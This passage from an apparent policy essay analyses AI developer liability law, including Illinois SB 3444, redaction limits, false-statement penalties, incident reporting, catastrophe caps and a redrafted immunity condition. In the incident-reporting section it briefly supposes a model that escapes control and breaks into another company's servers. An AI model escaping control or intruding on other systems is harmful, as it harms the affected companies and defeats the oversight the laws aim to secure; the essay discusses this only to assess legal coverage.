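Cazier and colleagues found that companies borrow wording after a judge accepts it, so court rulings may make documents more alike while a regulator's criticism makes them more specific. The study of SEC comment letters can't fully separate the letters' influence from that of new risks that prompted both the letters and the peers' revisions. It also measures text, not conduct, and a company could satisfy a reviewer by adding details that help nobody.

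An agency could easily read every protocol from five frontier labs, but it might face hundreds of model cards for products like the dosing tool. The effect of a published letter on other developers would matter more there. If the agency published a letter telling one developer to report error rates for kidney patients, competitors would have a reason to report theirs before anyone was hurt.

A content standard also needs revising as the products change, and it can't require measurements that nobody knows how to make. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model. A form could still include questions about which tests the developer ran and which result would stop a release.

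### Redactions, false statements and unreported incidents

Limits on redaction are meant to stop a developer from writing an informative document and then blacking out the useful parts. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would allow redactions on almost the same grounds as SB 3444, including security and trade secrets. Khan calls these grounds "broad enough to absorb almost anything" and proposes that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone be appointed to settle disputes. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how testers defeated a safeguard would help others do the same. There is little direct evidence on how well such limits work, and a developer could avoid them by leaving awkward facts out of the original.

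Penalties for false statements address invented test results. Under SB 3444, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, a false statement violates the Act only if it appears in the certificate that a developer files about an agreement with a federal agency, not in the protocol or the report on the model. SB 315 bans false statements more broadly, but its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a thousandth of the smallest property loss that SB 3444 covers. Loss of immunity would be a much stronger deterrent. Either penalty encourages developers to write vaguely, so the law also needs a standard for what the documents must contain.

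Withdrawing protection from developers that fail to report an incident targets those that learn of a danger and don't disclose it. SB 3444 has no reporting condition. The EPA's experience suggests that rewards for self-reporting mostly bring in minor violations, so a penalty for not reporting may work better for serious ones. But the penalty also gives developers a reason not to investigate. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so a developer can delay it by investigating slowly.

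The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Illinois's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, so a model that escapes and breaks into another company's servers might not count under that provision. A developer that misses the deadline should regain protection for later harms once it has reported the incident and fixed the problem. If it lost protection permanently, it would have no legal reason to report after the deadline.

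### Smaller protection, and none for catastrophes

Granting a presumption instead of immunity limits the damage when the other terms fail, because the patient can still win by proving carelessness even if the published documents are useless. In the earlier economic example, readers also had to prevent a smaller share of the harm to offset a presumption than to offset immunity. Legislators can remove this advantage by raising the standard of proof, as Ohio's HB 628 shows. They could also make the protection too weak to attract many developers, which may be part of what happened in Washington.

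Excluding catastrophic harm from legal protection would reverse SB 3444, which protects developers only from liability for catastrophes. Published documents are least useful for these harms, because catastrophes are too rare to test a developer's claims. Protection is easier to defend for harms that hospitals can count, such as wrong doses. OpenAI's blueprint supports liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor, although Khan notes that it states this only as a principle.

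A cap is a compromise in which the developer pays for a catastrophe only up to a fixed sum. The $50 billion developer in the earlier example could pay for 5% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a $10 billion cap would reduce that to 1%. The cap would help victims only if the law also required the developer to carry insurance, because the developer could otherwise put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with almost no assets. That insurance may be hard to buy. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks.

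### Redrafting a condition of SB 3444

A stricter version of SB 3444's first condition for immunity, which concerns the safety protocol, could read:

> (1) The developer:
>
> (A) published a protocol that answers every question on the state agency's form, redacted only what the agency allowed, and gave the agency an unredacted copy;
>
> (B) followed the protocol from the model's first internal use until the harm occurred, and gave 90 days' public notice before weakening any commitment;
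>
> (C) in the year before the harm, underwent an audit by an auditor whom the agency chose and paid from developers' fees, and corrected each material failure by the agency's deadline;
>
> (D) reported each critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to suspect it; and
>
> (E) made no materially false statement in the protocol, to the auditor or to the agency.
>
> A developer that breaches this paragraph keeps its protection against a particular harm only if it proves that the breach did not contribute to that harm. No exemption or alternative route to compliance in this Act satisfies this paragraph.

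The last sentence removes the bill's other ways to get immunity, such as signing the European code. The redraft still gives immunity for carelessness, and a developer could still answer the form with weak commitments unless the agency set minimum safeguards.

SB 315 will require the largest developers to follow a framework, pay for audits and report incidents, so they will bear much of the expense anyway. The redraft would add the unredacted filing and the notice period, and would remove any say they have over who audits them. For a company that is too small for SB 315's duties but has trained a model covered by SB 3444, nearly all of the expense would be new.

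The earlier example gives a rough limit on how much verification can cost. The developer would accept immunity only if it cost less than $11.9 million in total. Suppose an audit costs $2 million on top of the $1 million document. The law could then require up to $8.9 million of care, which would reduce the chance of harm to 1.7%, compared with 2.5% under liability. If the audit cost more than $4 million, any terms the developer would accept would lead to less care than liability does.

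Developers would also lose some of the certainty that makes immunity attractive. Under the original condition, a judge could read the protocol on the company's website and would only need to decide whether the company had followed it until release. Under the redraft, the judge would need the audit reports, the incident records and evidence of what the company did after release, so more cases would reach discovery, where the developer has to hand over its files. Some developers would decide that immunity wasn't worth it and remain liable.
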